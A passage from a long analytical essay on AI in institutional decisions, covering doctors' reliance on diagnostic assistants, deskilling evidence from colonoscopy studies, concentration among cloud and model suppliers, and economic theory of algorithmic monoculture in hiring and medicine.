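| Assistant wrong, doctor right at first | 48 | 31 | 17 |

The doctors made far more mistakes by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. The published counts imply that the assistant was right in about 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so a doctor who copied every answer would have been right more often than those who used their own judgment.

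When doctors thought a citation supported a wrong answer from the assistant, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. A citation that looks relevant seems to make people feel they have checked the answer. These numbers are small, and because every doctor answered alone first, some of the overall improvement may have come from a second look at the question.

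Other trials suggest that doctors can gain too little from a good system. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, in which those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

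Written cases favour the software, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen what to record. The evidence from real decisions comes from courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), studied American judges who could overrule a risk tool when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overruled it. The rest did better, so a rule forbidding all overrides would have prevented some good decisions as well as many bad ones.

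Each of the dermatologists would have done better on average by copying the assistant. But doctors were right in 48 cases that the assistant got wrong, and if everyone had copied it, nobody would have been left to point out those mistakes.

### Does the skill fade?

Doctors can catch such mistakes only if they stay good at working unaided. *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reported that 88 per cent of the doctors surveyed were concerned about losing skills, and that the worry was strongest among those with ten years or less in practice.

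The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

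The study compared two periods, and more changed between them than the doctors' exposure to AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The fall in detection rates persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were hurrying. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

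One of the study's secondary results makes lost skill look less likely. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before it was introduced. Randomised trials had found that such tools raise detection by about eight percentage points. Either these very experienced doctors declined so much in three months that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation is easier to believe. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors working without AI may have become less motivated and focused, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

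*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. It recorded how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of patients before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with the AI and 36.3 per cent after its removal, but after adjustment their final rate was no better than their rate before the AI.

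For both groups, the estimates after the AI was removed rule out a decline as steep as the Polish study's central estimate. But the two studies used different measures, and the Norwegian doctors were few, were not randomly assigned to use the AI, and had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. A doctor who trains with AI from her first day may never acquire the skill, and neither study shows how she would cope without AI.

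### Will institutions decay or adapt?

Two law professors at Boston University treat the loss of skill as part of a much larger decline. The argument that Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, make can be set out in steps:

1. Courts, universities and the press survive because they can adapt without losing public trust. For this they need expertise, open argument about their rules, and bonds between colleagues.
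2. People who hand tasks to AI lose skills and stop passing on what they know. This happens even when the AI is right.
3. AI systems bury moral choices in software, removing the points at which someone might have objected.
4. AI replaces contact between colleagues, and with it the solidarity that lets them disagree in good faith.
5. People under pressure to save time or money take shortcuts, so safeguards will not hold.
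6. Institutions that use AI as its makers intend will therefore become rigid, lose legitimacy and eventually fail.

The third step has good support, since Dutch programmers and the designers of Britain's asylum tools made choices that the people affected could not see. The evidence for the second step is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies show. The conclusion depends most on the fifth step. If that step is wrong, a hospital could use AI and still require its doctors to practise unaided, or a court could ban AI from some tasks, as one in five of the surveyed judges already do for their staff.

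Hartzog and Silbey describe a counterexample in a footnote. When commercial legal databases offered universities cheap access on condition that law schools trained students to use them, academics saw that their profession was becoming dependent and responded by building free public collections of law. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admired the paper but thought its criticisms applied to current generative AI, not to every possible approach. If he is right, better design might also prevent some of the damage.

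*AI as Social Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, places AI in the history of markets, bureaucracies and democracies. These let millions of strangers coordinate by reducing a complicated world to something simpler, such as a price or a category on a form. Language models do this to enormous bodies of text. The essay therefore treats AI as one more way of organising people, which will relieve some problems, worsen others and create new ones.

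The essay acknowledges that markets and bureaucracies absorbed older and more intimate ways of living, often with little regard for the people caught in them. It also points out that statistical models become more accurate in common situations by becoming less accurate in rare ones, and may not indicate when a situation is rare. A doctor who has learned from a thousand ordinary cases that the system is reliable will be least prepared to doubt it when an unusual patient arrives.

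To make their case, Hartzog and Silbey would need to show that institutions using AI become worse at correcting their own mistakes than similar institutions without it. They would have to follow both groups for years and separate the effects of AI from those of budget cuts. Useful signs would include fewer dissents, fewer reversals of decisions that followed the system's advice, and weaker unaided work from staff who trained with it. Evidence that individuals lose skills would not be enough, because an institution can notice the loss and respond.

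Defenders of the Knight essay's comparison would need to show that people can learn to contest a model's simplifications as they contested earlier ones. Railway companies could attack the US Army Corps of Engineers' cost-benefit figures because they could see the interest rates the Corps had assumed. The essay concedes that the patterns inside a language model are often obscure even to specialists. A doctor who disputes a model's diagnosis may therefore find no assumption to attack and have to examine the patient again.

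## Why a few providers supply the systems

An automated decision relies on several layers of technology, often supplied by different companies, and an institution usually chooses only the top layers. A hospital that no longer trusts its diagnostic software, for example, can buy another product, but the new one may run on the same language model as the old.

The British government's Consult tool, for example, sorts the public's replies to official consultations into themes. Civil servants built it, but it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, an article by the campaign group Privacy International. The Home Office's asylum tools use the same model.

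| Layer | What it contributes | Behind Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Choices for one institution or task | The consultation's questions and the themes officials accept |
| Application | Screens, and instructions to the model | Consult itself |
| General model | The ability to read and write text | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Cloud | Rented computers and storage | Microsoft's data centres, where OpenAI trained its models of that generation |
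| Chips | The calculations | Mostly Nvidia designs, which TSMC manufactures in Taiwan |

The government controls only the top two layers.

### What concentrates each layer

The lower layers cost a great deal to build and much less to extend to one more customer. A factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars before it produces anything, and it needs machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Training a leading language model is also very expensive. The developer can then copy the model for almost nothing, although every answer still uses computing power. A developer with a million customers can spread the cost of training across all of them, while a newcomer has to spend a similar amount before it has any customers.

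Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that a cloud company must invest heavily in data centres and servers and could recover little of the money if it left the market. Larger companies also have lower average costs. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. Such returns would normally attract competitors, but the CMA expected both companies to keep their lead.

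Applications are much cheaper to build, as the civil servants behind Consult showed. But a start-up selling to hospitals still has to compete with the company that supplies their patient records system, whose AI tools can open inside software that doctors already use all day.

Suppliers may also gain data as people use their systems. If thousands of doctors correct a tool's draft notes, its maker can learn from the corrections and improve the tool, which attracts more doctors. This advantage depends on whether contracts let the supplier use the data. Since 2023, OpenAI's default terms have kept it from training on what businesses send through its programming interface, so a model developer doesn't automatically learn from every hospital that uses its model.

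The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch cloud provider each year. Providers charge fees for moving data out, their services work differently, and staff trained on one cloud may not know another. Large customers often use several clouds but still spend most of their money with one. Changing the AI model a system uses is easier, and sometimes takes only a few lines of code. But a hospital that had tested a diagnostic tool with one model would need to test it again with the next, because instructions that work well with one model can work badly with another.

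Public buyers can reinforce these habits. The CMA's *Appendix K* describes G-Cloud, an online catalogue from which British public bodies can buy approved services without holding a competition. Public bodies bought £363 million of hosting through it in 2022–23. The government has also negotiated discounts and other standard terms with six large suppliers, including AWS, Microsoft and Google. A newer purchasing scheme requires competition, but officials said departments generally still preferred G-Cloud.

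Smaller providers complained that these arrangements favour the market leaders, though these smaller firms would gain from a change in the rules. The CMA did not list procurement among the features it found to harm competition. Official policy tells departments to use a range of suppliers, but the Cabinet Office said that departments already using a cloud had less reason to hold a competition when moving would cost them money.

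Strength in one market can also help a company in another. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for its software than it charged some of its own cloud customers. This made its rivals' clouds more expensive for anyone who needed Windows Server or Microsoft's database software. Walzer would have called this dominance, because Microsoft used its position in software to win cloud customers.

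The CMA's investigators recommended that the regulator consider special rules for Microsoft and AWS. According to the law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, the regulator instead accepted voluntary commitments on cloud services and planned to investigate only Microsoft's productivity software, including its email and office programs.

### Measuring concentration

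Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage market share and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when the largest firm takes share from the others, even if the number of firms stays the same.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Suppose four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market:

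40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

10,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 3.3

The market has four companies, but because they are unequal in size, it is as concentrated as a market with 3.3 equal companies. That is a score of about 3,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) uses Synergy Research Group's data to report that AWS had 26 per cent of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Alibaba and Oracle had 4 per cent each, and no other company had more than 3 per cent. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,360, the same concentration as a market divided equally among 7.4 firms.

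This makes the market look more open than it is for many institutions, because the world total includes Chinese companies that a British hospital, for example, is unlikely to use. For basic computing and storage in the UK and the European Economic Area, the CMA put the 2024 market shares of Microsoft and AWS at 30 to 40 per cent each and Google's at 5 to 10 per cent. The index was therefore between about 1,800 and 3,400, as it would be in a market split equally among three to five and a half firms.

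The trend is less clear. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows the three leaders' combined share rising from 61 to 63 per cent between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025. A year later it had returned to 61 per cent, and AWS had lost three points. Newer companies, including Anthropic and the chip-rental firm CoreWeave, had grown fast in a market that expanded by 55 per cent in a year. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of them would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

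Figures for language models are less reliable. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Those shares would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,800, equivalent to a market of roughly 3.6 equal firms. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, and its estimate covers businesses rather than courts or welfare offices. The shares had also changed a great deal in two years, so the market could be concentrated without the same company remaining the largest.

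### Many brands, few suppliers

Any of these figures can mislead if it covers the wrong layer. If ten companies sell diagnostic software to hospitals and each has a tenth of the market, the index is 1,000 and a hospital appears to have ten equal choices. But if six of the products run on one model, three on a second and one on a third, the index for models is 60² + 30² + 10², or 4,600, which is equivalent to about 2.2 equal-sized firms. If the first two models run on the same cloud and the third runs on another, the effective number of clouds is only 1.2.

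Real suppliers overlap in the same way. Anthropic counts as a separate company in the cloud figures, but it has relied heavily on Amazon and Google for computing power, and both have invested in it. HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut compete for customers in Britain, yet a power failure at a Google data centre in London affected all three in October 2026 (Haranas, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, 2026). The failure also affected courts and hospitals, and the problems lasted about six hours. Revolut's customers had trouble withdrawing cash and making transfers (Digital Journal, *Power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupting UK banks*, 2026).

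A much larger failure began on 12 November 2026, when Microsoft's online email service stopped working for organisations in more than 70 countries. Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden defect in the version of Windows on the servers that handled email connections. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers available, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto them, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft said its systems could normally cope with this combination, but the defect made the servers stop responding.

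A Microsoft Outlook outage stopped the UK Supreme Court and the city government of Austin, Texas, from receiving emails. It also disrupted Britain's National Health Service and the University of Cambridge, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). Deutscher (2026) reported in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* that some courts had to delay cases and that pharmacists warned of slower prescriptions. Some services for Anthropic's Claude were also affected, so an office that kept Claude as a backup for Microsoft's AI assistant might have had trouble with both.

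These institutions had lost a means of communication but could still make decisions, and many found a way around the problem. The Supreme Court's online portal still worked, and ABC News reported a Toronto hospital network's public notice that patient care was unaffected. An outage in a decision system could be harder to work around. If the computers at the Dutch student grants agency had failed in 1975, its officers could have assessed applications by hand, but the agency later replaced those officers with clerks who only typed in forms.

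### Cheaper models and private copies

Falling model prices are making it easier to avoid the largest providers. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that a customer sent to GPT-4. By August 2024 it charged $2.50 for GPT-4o. At such prices, a benefits office could afford to send each file to two or three rival models and compare the results. But low prices also make it harder for small developers to recover the cost of training, which can reduce the number of suppliers. The CMA found that some cloud prices had risen in recent years while others had fallen.

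Institutions can also run a model themselves. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that a model learned in training, which lets anyone with suitable computers run a copy. By late 2026, Chinese companies and the French firm Mistral offered capable open-weight models. Amazon joined them on 1 December with a model called Ergo, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The best closed models were still stronger, but a court that wants summaries of routine correspondence may not need one. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so a customer who dislikes one host can switch to another and keep the model.

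Governments have started to pay for alternatives. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with public weights and training data. Outsiders can examine what it was trained on, which most commercial developers do not allow. But they trained it on Nvidia chips, so the project still depended on a private company's hardware. Public money can also strengthen existing suppliers. Privacy International notes that the European Union announced a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros for AI, and that Britain signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to improve public services.

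An institution that runs its own copy of the software can keep working when a provider's service fails. Deutscher reported that the November outage did not affect organisations that ran Microsoft's email software on their own premises. But they had to maintain those servers themselves, which a small hospital may do less reliably than Microsoft. A large provider also has other sites to use if one building fails, while a hospital with one server room does not. After drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, customers could move their work to other Amazon sites, according to Haranas.

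An institution with a private copy of a model can also keep using it after the provider withdraws it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days, after complaints. A benefits office with its own copy could keep the exact version that assessed a claim, and a tribunal could rerun the claim on it a year later. The office could also keep claimants' records on its own computers.

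To run its own copy of a model, the office would need expensive chips that might sit idle overnight, whereas a cloud company can use the same chips for another customer. It would also need staff who could install and test newer models, or its copy would gradually become outdated. Many offices would end up hiring a contractor or renting machines from a large cloud company, which would leave them partly dependent on outside companies again.

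An office with a private copy would still depend on the choices the developer made in training. Staff could train the model further on their own cases, but often without knowing what it had originally learned from. If a thousand hospitals each ran the same downloaded model, any mistake the developer had trained into it would be present in all of them, even though a power failure at one would not stop the others.

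## What is lost, in theory, when many deciders share one system

Researchers call it a monoculture when many deciders use the same decision system, or systems so similar that they produce similar decisions. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field of the same crop. In a polyculture, deciders use systems that produce different judgments. The farming comparison illustrates the risk of a widespread failure, but theorists have found that a monoculture can also lower the quality of everyday decisions. Most of their models concern hiring, and not all of their conclusions apply to hospitals or courts.

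### Independent judges and correlated mistakes

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for having many judges in 1785. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong and that their errors are independent, so one member's error on a case makes another's no more or less likely. Under these conditions a larger group is more reliable than a smaller one, and a very large group is almost certain to be right. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three judges is right 65 per cent of the time, among 11 about 75 per cent and among 101 about 98 per cent. If judges are more likely to be wrong than right, larger groups are less reliable. When each judge is right only 40 per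 cent of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

Real judges seldom meet the condition of independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe as "notoriously violated". From premises they considered easier to defend, they proved a more modest theorem that large groups make mistakes but still do better than small ones. In *Jury Theorems*, they also argue that independence and competence are in tension. Doctors, for example, become more accurate by studying the same textbooks and trials, but they then share whatever mistakes those sources contain.

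Some simple algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose n judges each estimate a number, such as the chance that a tumour is malignant, and the group takes the average. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and each pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means the judges always make the same error. The variance of the group's average is then

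σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent judges. Adding more judges barely helps, because a group whose errors correlate at ρ can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent judges, which is about 1.7 here.

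| Correlation of errors | What 10 judges are worth | What 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to majority votes, because two groups with the same correlation between pairs can differ in how often most of their members are wrong at the same time. It also assumes that all the judges are equally good, but people usually adopt a shared system because they think it is better than the judges it replaces. A system whose typical error is half the size of one doctor's is as accurate as the average of four independent doctors, so a hospital that could consult only two doctors would do better with the system.

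In practice, though, institutions rarely average their judgments. Each employer or hospital makes its own decision about an applicant or patient, so it is unclear whether one institution benefits when others judge independently.

### How a better tool can produce worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's evaluator. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. The paper proves that, under two conditions, there is some level of accuracy at which both firms will adopt the algorithm even though both would hire better people, on average, if neither did.

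Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm that hires them. The firms can't see these values, only a ranking that may contain mistakes. The probability of each possible ranking is proportional to q raised to the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order. At q = 0.5, for example, the correct order is twice as likely as an order with one pair reversed and eight times as likely as the complete reverse. A smaller q means a more accurate ranking. Each firm's own evaluator has q = 0.5, and the shared algorithm is slightly better, at q = 0.46. The average value of a firm's hire depends on what both firms choose:

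| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

If its rival keeps its own evaluators, a firm gets 1.277 with the shared ranking and 1.241 without it. If its rival uses the shared ranking, the firm gets 1.236 with it and 1.229 without it. Each firm therefore does better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 1.236 each, which is less than the 1.241 each would have got if both had kept their own evaluators.

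The loss falls on whichever firm chooses second. The firm that chooses first gains from the better ranking, and its hire is worth 1.472 on average instead of 1.429. But its rival must then take the runner-up from the same list, who is worth exactly 1 on average. With its own ranking, the rival would have judged the two remaining candidates afresh and hired someone worth 1.054 on average. Sharing also makes the best candidate slightly more likely to go unhired, with a probability of 12.7 per cent when both firms share and 11.6 per cent when they judge separately.

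To explain why a fresh look helps, Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a committee that has ranked the applicants and hired its favourite, and has one more post to fill. It can hire the runner-up, or it can meet again the next day, rank the applicants again and hire the highest-ranked person remaining. The committee loses nothing by meeting again if its favourite is the same, and if its favourite is different, that person is still available. The first of the paper's two conditions is that when two equally accurate rankings have different favourites, the favourite on either list is better on average than the runner-up on the same list. The other is that a firm choosing second does better if a less accurate rival has gone first, because that rival leaves better people behind.

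The result resembles Braess's paradox in traffic planning, in which a new road slows everyone down because every driver has a reason to use it. But the loss is usually small, about half of one per cent here. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4 per cent in a case with a different pattern of errors. In another of their cases, with three firms, each hire was worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. They point out that losses of this size can persist without anyone noticing.

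The loss also disappears if the shared tool is good enough. If its q were 0.4 in the example above, firms that shared it would get 1.269 each, well above what they could get separately. A firm also doesn't always gain by making its own ranking. In one standard model of ranking errors, the firm that chooses second does as well with its rival's ranking as with an equally accurate one of its own. In a simulation with 15 candidates and another type of error, the second firm did better by copying its rival.

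### Many firms and many applicants

With only two firms, independence adds just one more assessment of each applicant. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) modelled a market with many firms and fewer places than applicants. Each firm gives every applicant a score equal to the applicant's true value plus an error. In a monoculture all firms share one score, while in a polyculture each firm's score has its own error. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above their cutoff, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoffs settle where every place is filled.

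An applicant in a polyculture therefore gets a job if her highest score clears the cutoff, even if most firms underrate her. Luck has little effect on who is hired if very large errors are rare enough, as they are when errors follow a normal distribution. The best of many scores then exceeds the true value by almost the same amount for everybody, so the highest scores put people in nearly the right order. Peng and Garg proved that, as the number of firms grows, the market comes to hire only the best applicants, however poor each firm's judgment is. In a monoculture, extra firms add no new information, so the shared algorithm's mistakes remain. With enough firms, separate evaluators can beat a shared algorithm that is much more accurate than any of them.

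This conclusion depends on the kind of errors firms make. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, examined errors with a long tail, where a few are enormous. An applicant's highest score then mostly reflects whichever firm made the largest error in her favour, and weak applicants are as likely to benefit from such errors as strong ones. As the number of firms grows, hiring in the polyculture becomes random. A monoculture does better because a single score still contains some information about the applicant. For errors between these two types, adding firms makes little difference. An employer deciding whether to give up its own evaluators would need to know how often they make very large errors, as well as how accurate they are on average.

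Applicants may also prefer a monoculture, because anyone whose shared score clears the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take her first choice. In a polyculture, many people have to settle for a firm lower on their list. Strong applicants have to weigh this advantage against the risk that one unlucky score in a monoculture leaves them with no job, when they would be almost certain to get one in a large polyculture with well-behaved errors.

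Each extra application in a polyculture is another chance of a high score, but in a monoculture it would only produce the same score again. Peng and Garg cite American college admissions, where applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. A polyculture gives these applicants an advantage over equally good ones who can't afford to apply so widely.

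### Who gets shut out

These models measure the quality of hires, but many critics of monoculture worry more about the people whom nobody hires. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that one employer with a silly rule, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces, does not wrong the applicants it turns away merely by being arbitrary. Employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. But if one system applies that rule for most employers, it can shut a person out of work altogether, which critics call systemic exclusion. Creel and Hellman thought a harm this serious needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that helps employers might not be justified if it shuts the same people out everywhere.

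Their objection holds even if the system does not discriminate against any group. A system could treat men and women equally well on average and still misjudge the same few people every time they applied. They proposed laws to stop one company's algorithm from dominating a sector, and suggested adding some randomness to decisions so that the same people would not always lose.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against this and other objections. They discuss Kyle Behm, an American job applicant who was repeatedly rejected and then learned that the firms had all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down for a mental health condition. They reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, however the firms judge them. They add that when firms share a ranking, someone the first firm passes over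 can still find work, because the next firm will want the highest-ranked applicant still available.

If nothing is known about the algorithms, any given group is equally likely to lose out in a monoculture or a polyculture. One biased algorithm is enough to exclude a whole group in a monoculture, but a polyculture can also exclude a group without all 90 algorithms sharing a bias. Hedden and Raghavan argue that people can miss out in a polyculture without being at the bottom of anyone's list. For example, a candidate whom every firm ranks second gets nothing if each firm has a different favourite. The risks differ if every available algorithm puts one group or another at the bottom, because a monoculture is then certain to exclude a group, while a polyculture may not.

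Separate algorithms can still make the same mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether a developer with one set of training data could produce several accurate models that would rarely all fail the same person. If a mistake comes from random choices during training, retraining the model can help. But if the data happen to include nobody from a small group of qualified people, every model may reject that group, and only more data will reliably fix this.

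Hedden and Raghavan are right that a monoculture need not leave more people without jobs, but Creel and Hellman were also concerned with whether those people were excluded for a good reason. In Peng and Garg's model with well-behaved errors, a monoculture is more likely to exclude people whom firms would hire if they had perfect information. Creel later argued that applicants also lose something when no human ever considers them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered does little for someone who still doesn't get the job, but this underrates what a rejected person can learn. Someone turned down by 90 separate evaluators has reason to think she should apply for a different kind of work, whereas if one algorithm made all 90 decisions, she has learned only how that algorithm rates her.

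### Freedom to choose and pooled judgment

In Peng and Garg's model of monoculture, every firm must use the shared score. In a real market, a firm that suspected the algorithm of overlooking good candidates could look for them itself. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, calculated how much this freedom limits the harm. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who worked on the papers above.) They let any number of firms choose among any number of sources of advice, some shared and some private, until no firm wanted to switch. The firms' hires are then worth, in total, at least half as much as they would be under the best possible assignment of sources to firms.

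The proof compares the people firms would hire under the best assignment with those they hire under the self-interested one. If at least half the value of the best assignment's hires comes from people whom earlier firms have already hired under the self-interested assignment, then that assignment has captured at least half the value. Otherwise, more than half the value comes from people who are still available when the firm that would hire them under the best assignment takes its turn. Firms could then expect to hire people at least that good by switching to the sources they would use under the best assignment. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least that well in total.

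The loss can come close to half in an extreme case. Suppose many firms are hiring from a vast number of candidates, only two of whom have any value, and those two are almost equally good. One tool always identifies the better of the two but ranks everybody else at random. Another always places both near the top but doesn't show which is better. If all the firms used the second tool, they would hire both. But each firm prefers the first tool because it might win them the best candidate, so together they almost always hire only one good person.

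The guarantee requires every source to be at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly, regardless of where it places the other candidates. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if bias can make the correct order as little as 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the best assignment can be up to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times as good as the self-interested one. This limit is 2 with no bias and 5 at δ = 0.5. If the bias is unlimited, the possible loss grows with the number of firms.

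This guarantee should reassure employers more than hospitals or benefits offices. Its benchmark is the best use of the available advice, so if every diagnostic product runs on the same model, hospitals could satisfy the guarantee while all making the same mistakes. The guarantee also depends on deciders being able to switch whenever it benefits them, but a British asylum caseworker cannot choose a different tool from the one the Home Office supplies.

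Hedden and Raghavan also defend shared systems on the ground that one system can combine many judgments. They simulated markets in which firms chose from 1,000 candidates using separate estimates, one shared estimate, or a shared average of all the separate estimates. The shared average produced the best hires whatever the number of firms. Separate estimates did nearly as well, and the single shared estimate did worse. A pooled system uses every estimate in each decision, whereas each firm in a polyculture uses only its own.

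The simulation made independent judgment look better than it usually is, because the firms' errors were unrelated. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, and that rival algorithms often learn from the same data. These correlations make a polyculture less valuable, but they also leave less independent information to pool. By the formula above, a pool of ten products whose errors correlate at 0.6 would be worth 1.6 independent ones.

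A pooled system also needs people to keep making independent judgments. Hedden and Raghavan concede that collecting the opinion of every hiring manager might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. Once the pooled system worked well, each firm would be tempted to save money by dismissing its own evaluators and relying on everyone else's. If every firm did this, the system would have no new independent judgments to combine.

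### Too little exploration

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it discourages people from trying things whose value is uncertain. If the first few recruiters to see a candidate's profile scroll past it, a hiring platform may treat this as evidence that she is weak and stop showing her profile to others. If the platform is wrong, later recruiters won't find out.

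Their model of this problem has two options with unknown success rates, such as two treatments for the same disease. Each doctor chooses the treatment with the better record so far. If the better treatment has an unlucky run early on, doctors abandon it, and its record can't recover because nobody is using it. Suppose that, given the early results, doctors who share all their data have a one in five chance of settling permanently on the worse treatment. If they instead form three groups that learn only from their own later patients, the chance that all three settle on the worse treatment is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If at least one group settles on each treatment, somebody who eventually compares the groups' records will find out which is better. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, such an observer is more likely to end up with the wrong answer under a monoculture than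 under a polyculture.

This knowledge comes from harm to patients in the groups that chose badly, and it helps later patients only if someone compares the records. Similarly, in Zubčić's simulations of groups with different norms, diversity helped only when the groups interacted.

Hiring forces some exploration even in a monoculture, because firms can't all employ their favourite candidate and most have to try someone further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan tested whether this was enough by simulating 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, in which every firm could see how all the hires had performed. Firms that started with separate information (a polyculture) still hired better people than firms that started with the same information, and they gave an outside observer a better idea of who the best candidates were. But a monoculture that started with everybody's information pooled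 hired much better people than either, and left the observer about as well informed as the polyculture did.

Programmers can also make a shared system explore deliberately by giving a bonus to options whose quality is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a Fortune 500 company's hiring data in which such an algorithm selected a more diverse set of candidates. They add that Google and Netflix already show users some results of lower estimated quality to learn from the response, and that people who ignore recommendations also provide useful information. But they doubt that users would accept the ideal amount of experimentation, since customers would not want to buy a car that is probably worse to inform future customers.

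Patients have even more reason to refuse a treatment their doctor thinks is inferior. Medicine's usual solution is the randomised trial, in which patients agree to let chance decide their treatment while doctors are still uncertain. If a shared system made doctors confident too early, they might never start the trial that would have corrected it.

### From hiring to courts and science

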